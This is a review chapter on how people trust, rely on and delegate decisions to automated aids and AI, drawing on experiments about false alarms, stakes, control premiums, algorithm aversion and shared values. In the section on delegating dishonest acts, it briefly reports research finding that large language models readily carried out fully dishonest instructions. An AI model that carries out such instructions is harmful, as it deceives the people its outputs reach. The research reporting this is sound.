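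Other experiments have found less harm from false alarms. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports that highlighting suspected faults did not make people more likely to accept false alarms. It suggests that participants could easily tell whether the marked area contained a fault. Dixon's students, by contrast, had to do mental arithmetic to check an alert. In the driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. The paper also cites a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something critical.

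*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) states the opposite general rule, that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do. This is partly because researchers measure different things. Dixon and colleagues measured the effect on people's work, which can suffer when a false alarm interrupts them, even if they trust the aid as much as before.

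The consequences of an error also affect how people judge it. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants images of people near railway tracks, with highlights marking everyone a simulated AI had supposedly detected. In each of three experiments, 33 participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. In the second, the average rating was 95 for sequences without errors, 79 for those with false alarms and 65 for those with misses.

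Much of the difference between ratings of misses and false alarms came from cases where someone was in danger. When Müller compared only errors away from the tracks, participants rated misses lower than false alarms if the person or object was close to the train, but not if it was farther away. Danger also lowered ratings in the first experiment. Sequences in which the AI missed a hard-to-see person received an average rating of 36 when the person was on the tracks just ahead, and 82 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. The ratings therefore don't reliably measure how well it detected people, though the danger would matter to anyone deciding whether to let it drive a train.

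### Errors that look easy or end badly

Müller's first experiment also compared misses that people would find more or less understandable. The average rating fell from 95 to 66 when the missed people were relatively hard to see, and to 54 when they were in plain sight. The drop for a hard-to-see miss was more than twice the further drop for an obvious one. Participants were not very forgiving of difficult cases, since even misses of barely visible people lowered the rating to about 70.

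Earlier research that Müller cites found that people use their own eyesight to guess what a machine can detect, and that they underestimate the reliability of detectors that fail on easy-looking images. Image-recognition systems can fail on images that people find easy and succeed on ones they find hard, so an obvious miss is weaker evidence of how a system will handle difficult cases than it would be for a person. The inference is often reasonable with people, because a driver who overlooks someone in plain sight probably isn't paying attention and may well miss people in shadow too.

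An aid's error can lower trust more when it leads to a bad outcome, even if the aid was no less accurate. In an experiment reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants tried to recognise images, received an aid's recommendation and then answered again. They rated their trust after each of 40 trials. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, even though the participant could have rejected the recommendation. Similarly, a medic who catches the software's error in time may lose less trust in it than one who acts on the same error.

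### When more is at stake

Higher stakes should not always make people rely less on an aid. The best threshold for acting depends on the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error, so doubling both costs leaves it unchanged. People then have more reason to decide carefully, but no reason to become more or less willing to act on the same evidence. Experiments on high stakes often change something else as well, which makes their results hard to compare.

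Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use a simulated self-driving car in which they could watch videos. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, the researchers added heavy rain and slight swerves, and told participants that half their pay depended on how well the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale. Drivers took over 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3, and spent 27% of their time looking at the video, down from 42%.

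These drivers appear to have responded sensibly, but the swerves were also evidence that the car was driving less well, so the study cannot separate the effects of higher stakes and lower competence. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* suggests that this distinction matters, because in its scenarios risk had little or no effect on trust when the car performed reliably but reduced trust when it performed poorly.

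Financial stakes provide a cleaner test of how the cost of errors changes reliance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Their AI almost always got these questions wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In two of the experiments, some participants could request AI advice, and some gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining.

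With money at stake, participants requested advice less often. The average fell from 5.44 to 4.93 of the six questions in one experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the other. The share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%, respectively. Participants without AI still did considerably better, answering 27% to 33% correctly.

Under these payoffs, a person should answer only if she is more likely to be right than wrong. Yet paid participants with AI declined only 2% of questions in one experiment and 8% in the other. In the experiment that measured confidence, they were nearly twice as confident as paid participants without AI. A penalty for errors can make people demand more certainty before answering, but it helps little if they are already certain of a wrong answer.

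*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes could increase reliance on bad advice. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and offered them a £1.50 bonus for accuracy, and told the other that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus. People in the high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI but accepted more of its wrong advice. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, with a median of 3.38 in both.

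In the low-stakes group, participants who had been right at first were more likely to stick to their answer against wrong advice if they took longer to decide. Taking longer had no such benefit in the high-stakes group. By contrast, *Raising the Stakes* (2024), a separate paper with the same main title, concluded that performance pressure improves decisions made with AI.

Differences in the alternatives to following the aid may explain some of the disagreement. Ebinger's drivers could take the wheel, and Marcoccia's participants could decline to answer. Johnson's participants had to make a diagnosis in a task they had just learned. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure, possibly because this spreads the responsibility. If so, higher stakes lead people to choose whatever seems safest, which may be their own judgement in one task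 and the aid's advice in another.

### Who decides what an error costs

Even when the stakes are clear, choosing between equally accurate aids requires comparing the costs of their errors. Suppose two aids are each 90% accurate, making 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The first makes 20 misses and 80 false alarms, and the second makes 80 misses and 20 false alarms. If a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the first aid's errors cost 280 in total and the second's cost 820, so the first aid is better. If a false alarm costs 10 and a miss costs 1, the totals are reversed and the second aid is better.

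Evidence can help estimate the harm from each kind of error. Doctors might find out how often soldiers die after software misses their bleeding, and how often a needless evacuation delays someone else's treatment. But these harms fall on different people, and the counts don't determine how much of one harm is worth accepting to avoid the other. Models that explain reliance by the cost of errors therefore contain a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much weight each harm gets.

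The designer often makes that judgement by choosing the aid's threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" common in safety-related work, in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events. Most of the resulting alarms are false, so operators may respond more slowly or stop responding, even to true alarms.

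The designer and the user may also weigh errors differently. Meyer and Kuchar explicitly assume that costs and benefits are the same for the operator as for the system as a whole, but this might not be true of a medic and the designer of her triage software. They can agree that 16% of the alarms are true and that a miss costs 100, but if the designer puts the cost of a needless evacuation at 10 and the medic puts it at 30, they can still disagree about whether she should act on an alarm.

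## Why people hand over a decision or keep it

People deciding whether to delegate a decision compare the aid with themselves. They may also want a say in the result for its own sake, or worry about who will be held responsible for it. So a medic could refuse to let triage software assign helicopter seats even if she and its designer agree on how often it errs and how much harm each error does.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

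In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray reported that operators generally use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and work by hand when the reverse is true. Participants ran the simulated orange juice plant from the 1992 study, and rated both their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Moray then modelled U(t), the percentage of time that an operator used automatic control on trial t. In simplified notation, the model is:

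U(t) = φ·U(t−1) + A·[T(t) − S(t)] + B + a(t)

T is trust and S is self-confidence, so the bracket is positive when the operator trusts the automation more than herself. The term with U(t−1) represents inertia, people's tendency to keep using whatever they used on the previous trial. B is each person's constant leaning towards automatic or manual control that neither rating explains, and a(t) is random variation.

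Suppose φ is 0.6, A is 10 and B is 20. An operator with a trust of 7 and a self-confidence of 6 settles at 75% automatic control. If a fault lowers her trust to 5, she now trusts herself more than the automation, but she still uses it 55% of the time on the next trial. Her use then falls to 43%, 36% and eventually 25%. Another operator with a trust of 7 but a self-confidence of 8 would settle at 25% without having seen a fault.

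The model accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in people's use of the three automatic controllers. Inertia probably contributes a good deal to these figures, since someone who rarely changes modes is easy to predict from her previous trial. Another experiment in John Lee's thesis had similar results with different faults, and people's leanings in it corresponded to their general attitudes to automation. The juice in all of these experiments was simulated, so bad choices spoiled no real product.

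An operator's self-confidence can change even when the aid does not. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, concludes from Lee and Moray's work that faults in the system reduce trust, while the operator's own accidents reduce self-confidence. So a medic who has just misjudged a patient might hand more decisions to software even though she trusts it no more than before.

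Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modeled operators as switching abruptly between manual and automatic control. In their model, an operator's preference is her trust minus her self-confidence. She changes mode only when that difference passes a threshold, so a slight preference for the other mode has no effect. Gao and Lee checked the model against an experiment with 24 participants, who usually spent either all or none of a trial in automatic control.

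With the values Gao and Lee chose, trust moves halfway towards the operator's current belief about the automation at each step, and the threshold is 0.27. In an example without random variation, an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6 while the automation's capability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, and she perceives the drop perfectly. Her trust falls to 0.55, 0.38 and 0.29 over three steps. It is below her self-confidence after one step, but the gap exceeds the threshold only after the third, when she takes over. If an engineer then repairs the automation and she can see that it works, she switches back after five more steps.

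A person might take much longer to return to automation if she can't watch it while working by hand. Gao and Lee contrast radar, which an air traffic controller can observe even when she doesn't accept its information, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, which people can judge only by using it. Someone who stops using the sorter after a jam gets no new evidence that might change her mind. The model also uses a higher threshold for risky decisions. This fits a 1994 finding by Victor Riley, reported in the EUROCONTROL review, that people took longer to turn automation back on after a failure when the risk was high.

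Gao and Lee's model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance across four conditions, but they chose its settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a later paper that used data from 340 participants, found effects on reliance that depended on the combination of trust and self-confidence, which also suggests that the two need to be considered together.

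### The price of control

These models mostly treat delegation as a matter of who will do the job better. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found that people will also give up money to make a choice themselves. They analysed data from 50 people who chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block of trials the better shape earned £10, and in another it avoided a £10 loss. The outcomes were random, so nobody could do better than chance.

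After 120 practice trials, participants could leave each choice to an adviser they knew was a computer algorithm. The screen showed the adviser's success rate and fee, so participants did not have to guess its competence. For example, a participant would earn £7 on average by using a free adviser that was right 70% of the time, compared with £5 by choosing alone.

Delegating was the better option on half of the trials, but participants delegated on only 29%. They kept the choice on almost half of the trials where delegating would have paid more, and delegated on about 5% of the trials where it would have paid less. On average, an adviser had to be worth £8.15 before participants were as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves. That is £3.15 more than they could expect to earn by choosing themselves, a difference called the control premium. When they faced losses, the premium was £4.18.

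Overconfidence explains only part of this. Participants believed they picked the right shape 57% of the time. After allowing for each person's estimate, the researchers still found premiums of £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. Participants were also fairly accurate about how often they had made the right choice between delegating and deciding for themselves, which suggests they knew control was costing them money. However, the researchers paid out the average of ten randomly chosen trials, and participants' choices lowered their expected earnings by only about 70p.

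Choosing between meaningless shapes is also very different from choosing between wounded soldiers. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value control less when choosing is unpleasant or when they do not want to be responsible, and think that delegation itself might then become attractive. Their participants never had a human adviser, so the premium they placed on control is not evidence of a special dislike of machines. In an earlier experiment they cite, people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer quiz questions correctly. Given their beliefs about who would be right, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time.

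### Keeping a small say in the result

People may accept an aid they would otherwise reject if they can change its output even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. They could also use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, most of them had to choose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

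The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it. They ran one study with 288 people in a university laboratory and another with 816 online.

| Changes allowed | Chose the model in the laboratory | Chose the model online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
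| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Participants deciding whether to use a forecasting model evidently wanted some control over its forecasts but cared little about how much. Permission to adjust each forecast by up to two percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 68%, almost as large an increase as permission to adjust by up to ten. A two-percentile adjustment can barely improve a model that is wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and participants who could adjust by two changed forecasts by only 1.3 on average.

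Only the people who accepted the model unchanged fully delegated, since everyone else could still intervene in individual forecasts. A third study, with 818 people online, suggests that a period of shared control might encourage full delegation later. Participants made ten forecasts with a model that they either could or could not adjust, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Among those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% then chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of the others. But the others had made no forecasts of their own in that round, so they had not learned how inaccurate their own judgement was.

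Limiting people's changes also helped accuracy. In the second round, people who could adjust the model by up to ten percentiles and chose to do so were off by 17.9 on average, compared with 20.3 for people who chose to adjust it freely and 24.5 for people who used only their own judgement. The model alone was off by 18.2. Bonuses in these studies were at most $5 in the laboratory and $1 online, and a bad forecast didn't harm the student.

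In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another person's forecasts if they could change them. The forecasts came from an earlier participant who was not an expert. As with the control premium, part of the apparent reluctance to use machines seems to be reluctance to let anyone else make the final decision.

### Who answers for the result

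Delegating to a person differs from delegating to a machine, partly because a person can judge whoever hands over the work. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared the two in two experiments with a simulated industrial process. Participants could hand over some of the work to automation or, in an equivalent situation, to a supposed human partner. They delegated more when they had more trust in the automation or the partner, but the link was weaker with the partner.

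The second experiment also found that participants' delegation depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to their partner, but only when the partner was human. An operator who has just run the process badly may worry that a colleague will think her careless or lazy if she hands it over. She has no reason to worry about this when she hands it over to an automatic pump.

Responsibility may help explain why trust mattered more with automation. An operator can share the blame with a colleague who accepts a task and does it badly, but she may feel solely responsible for what a machine does after she switches it on. She would then need to be surer of the machine before using it. People and machines also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show that responsibility made the difference.

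People can also prefer to delegate a decision to AI rather than to another person. *Rise of the Machines* (Cindy Candrian and Anne Scherer, 2022) links this preference to the belief that a machine has no interests of its own. A financial adviser may recommend the fund that pays her the highest commission, and a commander choosing who should fly out may favour his friends. An investor or a soldier might accept a somewhat less capable machine to avoid this risk.

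In Mayer and colleagues' account of trust between people, this reason concerns benevolence rather than ability. It is a limited reason to trust a machine, because software with no interests of its own can still serve the interests of the people who built it. A company that fears lawsuits over missed haemorrhages may set its triage software to raise too many alarms. A soldier could then lose his evacuation seat to someone who didn't need it, even though the software gained nothing.

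### Distance from a dishonest act

Some people may delegate because they would rather not do something themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a task that rewarded cheating. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others chose how to instruct a machine that reported for them.

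When people reported the die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll. When they only had to set a goal, somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, the figure fell to between 12% and 16%. Someone who asks the machine to favour profit may feel less responsible for the lie because she doesn't have to state it, as she would if she told the machine to report a two as a six.

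Cheating increased whether participants had to delegate or could choose to, so the experiments provide better evidence about what people ask of a machine than about why they delegate. In another part of the research, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for people or for large language models. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Someone who intends to cheat therefore has a practical reason to choose a machine, besides any comfort she takes from not doing it herself.

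The die-roll task involved small sums and no visible victim. The same distance from the decision might appeal to a medic who finds it easier to tell software to save as many soldiers as possible than to name the one who must stay behind. However, many people object to machines making moral decisions at all.

### High trust without full delegation

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, October 2026) measured both trust and willingness to delegate. The participants were 56 people from engineering courses at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computer science. Each watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. They then saw an answer presented as an AI's, though some participants were shown the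 correct answer from the dataset instead.

After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4. They also said whether, if they needed a summary of a similar video, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result independently, or delegate fully. When a participant's trust was one point higher than usual, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31).

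The estimate is a fifteenfold increase in the odds of delegating fully, not in the probability. For a participant with a 10% chance of delegating fully at her usual level of trust, it implies a chance of about 62% with one more point of trust, with an interval from 44% to 78%. Even a rise to 44% would be a large effect. The effect may partly reflect the order of the questions, since participants rated their trust immediately before answering the one about delegation and may have tried to make the two answers agree.

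High trust still led to full delegation only some of the time:

| Choice for a similar task | Low trust (0–2) | High trust (3–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the AI's help | 88 | 26 |
| Use it and check | 84 | 146 |
| Delegate fully | 3 | 45 |

Participants kept control in 172 of the 217 high-trust trials, or 79%. Even when they gave the highest rating, they chose to check the AI's work in 37 of 64 cases. Participants fully delegated at low trust in only three cases, two of which had a rating of 2, the middle of the scale. In this study, trust was close to necessary for full delegation but far from sufficient.

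Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, without a corresponding rise in trust. The odds of greater willingness to delegate rose by about 22% with each successive video. Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether participants were learning the task, growing comfortable with the AI or getting tired. If tiredness was the cause, people may delegate more readily when they are less able to notice a mistake.

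Half of the participants saw the AI's answer with an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video, and 16 of these 28 edited it. People with the diagram chose to delegate more to the AI, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in trust. This resembles the effect of adjustable forecasts, but the groups were small and uneven, and the estimate was extremely imprecise. The study also found no reliable evidence that the diagram made people's delegation match their trust more closely.

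The study's main weakness is that participants didn't actually delegate anything. They were unpaid volunteers describing what they would do with a future video, and their choice had no effect on the next task. Checking an AI's work takes more time than saying one would check it, so the study may overstate how often people would keep control. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what users actually hand over, how they check it and when they take control back, since "use it and check" could mean anything from glancing at one scene to redoing the whole task.

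Checking can use up the time that an aid was meant to save. The EUROCONTROL review describes a simulated trial of a planning tool for air traffic control. The tool sometimes led planners to send one aircraft climbing in front of another. The plans were safe, but the controllers who had to carry them out did not trust them and watched these aircraft closely. This mistrust was one reason given for the trial's failure to show that controllers could handle more traffic with the tool.

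## Where the idea of trust through shared values comes from

Lee and Moray's equations for trust and reliance don't include whether a person and an aid share values. The idea that shared values affect trust came from a separate field, which studies how the public judges hazards such as nuclear waste and pesticides. Most people can't work out for themselves whether a waste store will leak, so they have to decide whether to believe the agency that runs it. In the 1990s, the psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people in this position trust an agency if it seems to care about the same things as they do.

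### Salient value similarity

Earle and Cvetkovich called their theory salient value similarity. A value is salient if it bears on the problem at hand, so two parties can share the relevant values without agreeing about everything. A hiker who thinks that forests exist mainly for people to enjoy may distrust a forest service that closes trails to protect an owl, even if she votes for the same party as its managers.

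Earle and Cvetkovich measured value similarity by asking people to rate an agency on six scales, such as whether it shared their goals, thought like them and acted as they would. In two studies of an agency that managed nuclear waste, value similarity correlated with stated trust at 0.66 and 0.68. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) used the same scales for advisers on many different hazards and found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30.

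People do not always trust an agency that seems to share their values. In group discussions in California, some people believed the US Forest Service shared their wish to protect endangered species but did not always act on it. They tended to trust the agency anyway if they thought tight budgets or political pressure excused it, and to distrust it if they blamed it for giving in to such pressure.

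Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In their model, shared values lead people to trust the institutions responsible for a technology, and this trust leads them to see more benefit and less risk in it. The model fitted the answers for all three very well. The link between perceived risks and perceived benefits weakened when the researchers controlled for trust, as it would if trust influenced both.

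However, a survey cannot easily show which belief came first. A student who already likes nuclear power may conclude that the people running the plants are sensible and think as he does. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) acknowledges that most of the studies are surveys and calls for experiments on whether trust shapes attitudes to a technology or follows from them.

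Researchers have also questioned the premise that people rely on trust because they lack knowledge. The main evidence for it was Siegrist and Cvetkovich's 2000 study of 90 students and 25 hazards. Trust in the authorities correlated with perceived risks and benefits only for hazards that the students felt they knew little about. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024). They found that trust had a slightly stronger effect on perceived risk when people felt they knew a lot (a standardised effect of −0.18) than when they felt they knew relatively little (−0.15).

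The main question in both studies was about confidence in the authorities' regulation, which is closer to competence than to values. But when Pauer and colleagues analysed answers about whether the authorities were motivated to prevent harm, the effect of knowledge again went against the original finding. In another exploratory analysis, trust mattered slightly more when people felt they had little personal control over a hazard. Users of decision aids are often experts, and these results give no reason to think expertise would make them indifferent to an aid's priorities.

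### Trust in motives and trust in competence

An agency can share people's values and still be bad at its job. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003) therefore separated two reasons to cooperate with someone in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context*. The first, which they called trust, is the judgement, based on similar values, that the other party would act as one would oneself. The second, confidence, is based on past performance. Lee and See's definition of trust covers both, so Twyman and colleagues' terms, "trust in motives" and "trust in competence", are less confusing.

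Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher tested the model on 1,313 Swiss adults, asking them, among other things, whether they would accept electromagnetic fields in their neighbourhood. After minor changes, the model fitted the data very well, and both kinds of trust affected people's willingness to cooperate. However, past performance was only weakly linked to trust in competence, while trust in motives affected trust in competence directly. The researchers suggested that people knew too little about electromagnetic fields to judge anyone's record, so they judged competence from motives instead.

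Even a good record may have little effect on trust when people feel strongly about an issue. For *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, Earle and Siegrist (2008) mailed questionnaires to residents of Washington State and German-speaking Switzerland. The questionnaires described officials who had used a fair or an unfair procedure to decide whether to tighten controls on a hazard or keep them to a minimum. When the issue was morally important to the American respondents, their trust depended on what the officials had decided, and a fair procedure made no difference. When it was unimportant, the procedure had a moderate effect on trust and the decision had none. The main findings were the same in Switzerland.

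In the model, a procedure is a kind of performance. If the result applies to machines, a medic who objects to the priority that triage software follows might not trust it, even with evidence that it works exactly as its makers promised.

Surveys do not always separate the two kinds of trust clearly. Wouter Poortinga found that ratings of competence, care, fairness and openness in the regulation of five risks formed a single general dimension of trust. People who think an agency is competent probably tend to think it is caring too, so it is hard to tell from a survey which belief matters more.

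Twyman and colleagues avoided this problem by varying competence and values independently. They asked 152 students at University College London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, rail travel, mining and taking ecstasy. For each activity, students saw an estimate from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation, then made their own. The sources' estimates varied around the figure the researchers treated as correct, with a standard deviation of 5% for one source and 20% for the other. Students saw the correct figure after each of their first 16 estimates, which let them learn which source was better. They then made 16 more without feedback.

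The students saw a photograph and a short text introducing an adviser from each source. They had earlier agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". One adviser had given the same answers as the student to all five, and the other the opposite answers. The more accurate adviser shared the values of half the students, and the less accurate adviser shared the values of the other half. The researchers also varied whether the adviser matched the student's sex and age group.

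The researchers measured trust both from ratings and from how close students' own estimates were to each adviser's. On the scale, 0.5 means equal trust in the two advisers, and higher numbers mean more trust in the accurate one. Average trust was 0.55 to 0.57 based on ratings and 0.58 to 0.61 based on estimates, so students used the better advice somewhat more than their ratings suggested. They trusted the accurate adviser significantly more when that adviser shared their values, and also when the adviser was of similar age and the same sex. Accuracy and shared values affected trust separately, and there was no sign that shared values made students more forgiving of inaccurate advice.

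The experiment is better evidence that values affect trust than that they should affect it. Someone's opinion of money is a poor guide to how well he can estimate deaths from scuba diving, and the students had already seen 16 results that were relevant to that ability. Each student compared two advisers with opposite values, so the experiment cannot show whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it. Both advisers were also presented as people rather than automated aids.

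### Why researchers extended the idea to machines

The risk of scuba diving has a correct value, at least in principle, but a triage decision may have no agreed answer to judge software against. People have also been reluctant to let machines make such decisions, even when the results were good.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. People objected to machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good. A belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel partly explained their objection. That belief differs from thinking a machine has the wrong priorities, since a person might believe software follows exactly the right rule and still object that it cannot understand what a death means.

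One of the nine studies examined whether people would accept a machine more readily if it only gave advice. Limiting the machine to advice may not satisfy everyone. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite earlier research in which people preferred doctors who made medical decisions without consulting an algorithm.

Many ordinary decisions also seem to depend on taste or feeling. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. People used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed to have more humanlike emotions.

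Making the task seem more objective also helped. A Boston University summary describes a test of two Facebook advertisements for an algorithm's dating advice. People were more likely to click on the one that claimed objective data was the best way to choose whom to date. The claim presented a question of taste as one with a right answer, for which competence might seem to be enough, but it did not make the algorithm any better. A company could sell triage software the same way, by telling medics that data had determined who should be flown out first when the software followed a priority that many of them would reject.

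These studies came before most people had used a chatbot, and newer results are more mixed. In a preregistered online experiment, participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and were given varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. But the participants only had to evaluate each answer, which commits a person to much less than letting its author decide.

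Schelble and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI advisers in scenarios involving ethically difficult decisions. People felt less stress and less responsibility when the advice came from an AI, but believed that the AI advisers performed worse. Worse performance is hard to define when experts disagree about the right decision. Participants may have doubted that an AI would understand the situation, or expected it to give too little weight to something they cared about. Researchers can separate these explanations only by varying a machine's values directly, as later experiments did.

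### Whether a machine can share anyone's values

Lee and See themselves raised the main objection to applying this research to machines. Loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people, but they reflect a person's intentions. Automation, including software that triages soldiers, has no intentions.

Earle and Siegrist's version of the model has a similar implication, because it treats an action as information about values only if the action comes from an agent. An object's behaviour counts only as performance, so a person could trust the object's competence but not its motives. Whether the model applies to an AI therefore depends on whether people see the AI as an agent or an object.

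Lee and See gave two replies. The first is that people design automation for a purpose, so it embodies their intentions even though it has none of its own. This works well for a formula whose designers chose every weight, but less well for a system that learned from thousands of past evacuations, because such a system may favour some soldiers in ways nobody intended. If the software's values are those of its designers, the medic is trusting the designers, and she needs to know what they wanted and whether they managed to build it.

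Their second reply is that people may attribute motives to automation anyway, especially as it becomes more sophisticated and acquires human characteristics such as speech. Lee and See cite research by Clifford Nass and colleagues on computers that seemed to have personalities. Dominant users tended to like a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to like one that said "Perhaps you should do this".

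People respond to machines only partly as they do to other people, though. In a brain-imaging study that Lee and See describe, cooperating with another person activated two brain areas, only one of which responded when the partner was a computer. Bigman and Gray's participants also did not think machines had complete minds. More importantly, people can be wrong about a machine's motives. A patient may trust a program because its gentle voice makes it seem kind, but the voice is not a good reason to trust it.

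A third reply applies even if the software has no intentions. Software that ranks casualties must give some considerations more weight than others, and its rankings reveal something about that weighting. A medic can compare those rankings with the ones she would have made.

This fits Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher's 2003 definition of trust as a judgement that another party would act as one would oneself. Benevolence requires goodwill towards the person who trusts, which this definition does not. Software can act as a medic would without wishing her well, so it can have values similar to hers in the relevant sense without being benevolent. This seems the best answer to the objection, but only because it gives up the claim that a machine can care about anyone.

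Without that claim, a medic knows only that the software has weighed past cases as she would. In a case new to both, she has less reason to expect the same of it than of a colleague who cares about the wounded, because such a colleague may notice when a rule no longer serves them and break it.

It can also be hard to infer a weighting from choices. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, point out that different values can support the same decision. One adviser might tell a parent to turn down a promotion because children need their parents around, and another because staying free could lead to a better job later. A program that evacuates the youngest soldier first will make the same choice as one that evacuates the soldier most likely to survive, if the youngest is also the most likely to survive. A medic would have to see cases where the two rules conflict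 to tell which one the software followed.

### What trust questionnaires ask

Questionnaires that measure trust in automation have only gradually come to include motives and morals. To develop the twelve-statement Trust in Automation Scale in 2000, Jian and colleagues asked people to describe trust, judge how closely various words related to it, and compare pairs of words for similarity. They did not start from a theory of trust, and the resulting statements concern trust and distrust in general and do not correspond to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose.

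Also in 2000, Madsen and Gregor produced a 25-item questionnaire based on existing theories and suggestions from experienced computer users. It covered reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues adapted it to match Lee and See's theory, using the reliability items to measure performance, the understandability items to measure process and the faith items to measure purpose. This gave researchers a separate score for purpose. But faith here means trust in a system regardless of its past behaviour, and a person can have that without knowing what the system gives weight to.

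Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman included explicitly moral items in their Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust for robots. People rate whether a robot is reliable and competent, and also whether it is, for example, ethical or sincere. They can answer that a quality does not fit the robot, so someone who thinks a machine cannot be sincere does not have to rate it as insincere.

Even these items do not measure value similarity. A medic may consider it ethical to evacuate the soldier most likely to survive first, yet still prefer to evacuate the one closest to death. Earle and Cvetkovich's older scales suit this case better because they measure whether the other party acts as the medic would.

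The choice of questionnaire affects results. Researchers pooled data from four flight-simulator experiments in which 129 students had rated the same imperfect alarm system on both Jian's scale and Chancey's. The two scales were only weakly related. Answers to Jian's trust statements predicted scores for performance, process and purpose on Chancey's scale to a small or moderate degree, while answers to Jian's distrust statements predicted none of the three.

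The scales also led to different conclusions within single experiments. In one, a harder flying task lowered trust on Chancey's scale but had no effect on Jian's. In another, students given three tasks instead of two trusted the alarm system more on Jian's scale but not on Chancey's. All four experiments took place in one laboratory with a simple alarm system, so the scales might agree more closely for other kinds of automation.

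Two studies that use different scales may therefore disagree about what affects trust without either being wrong. A single average from Jian's scale can also be misleading, because it treats distrust as the absence of trust, while the pooled data suggest that the two are distinct. A medic who expects software to be right but is also wary of it would get the same average as a colleague with no strong opinion.

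## Experiments that vary how far an aid shares a person's values

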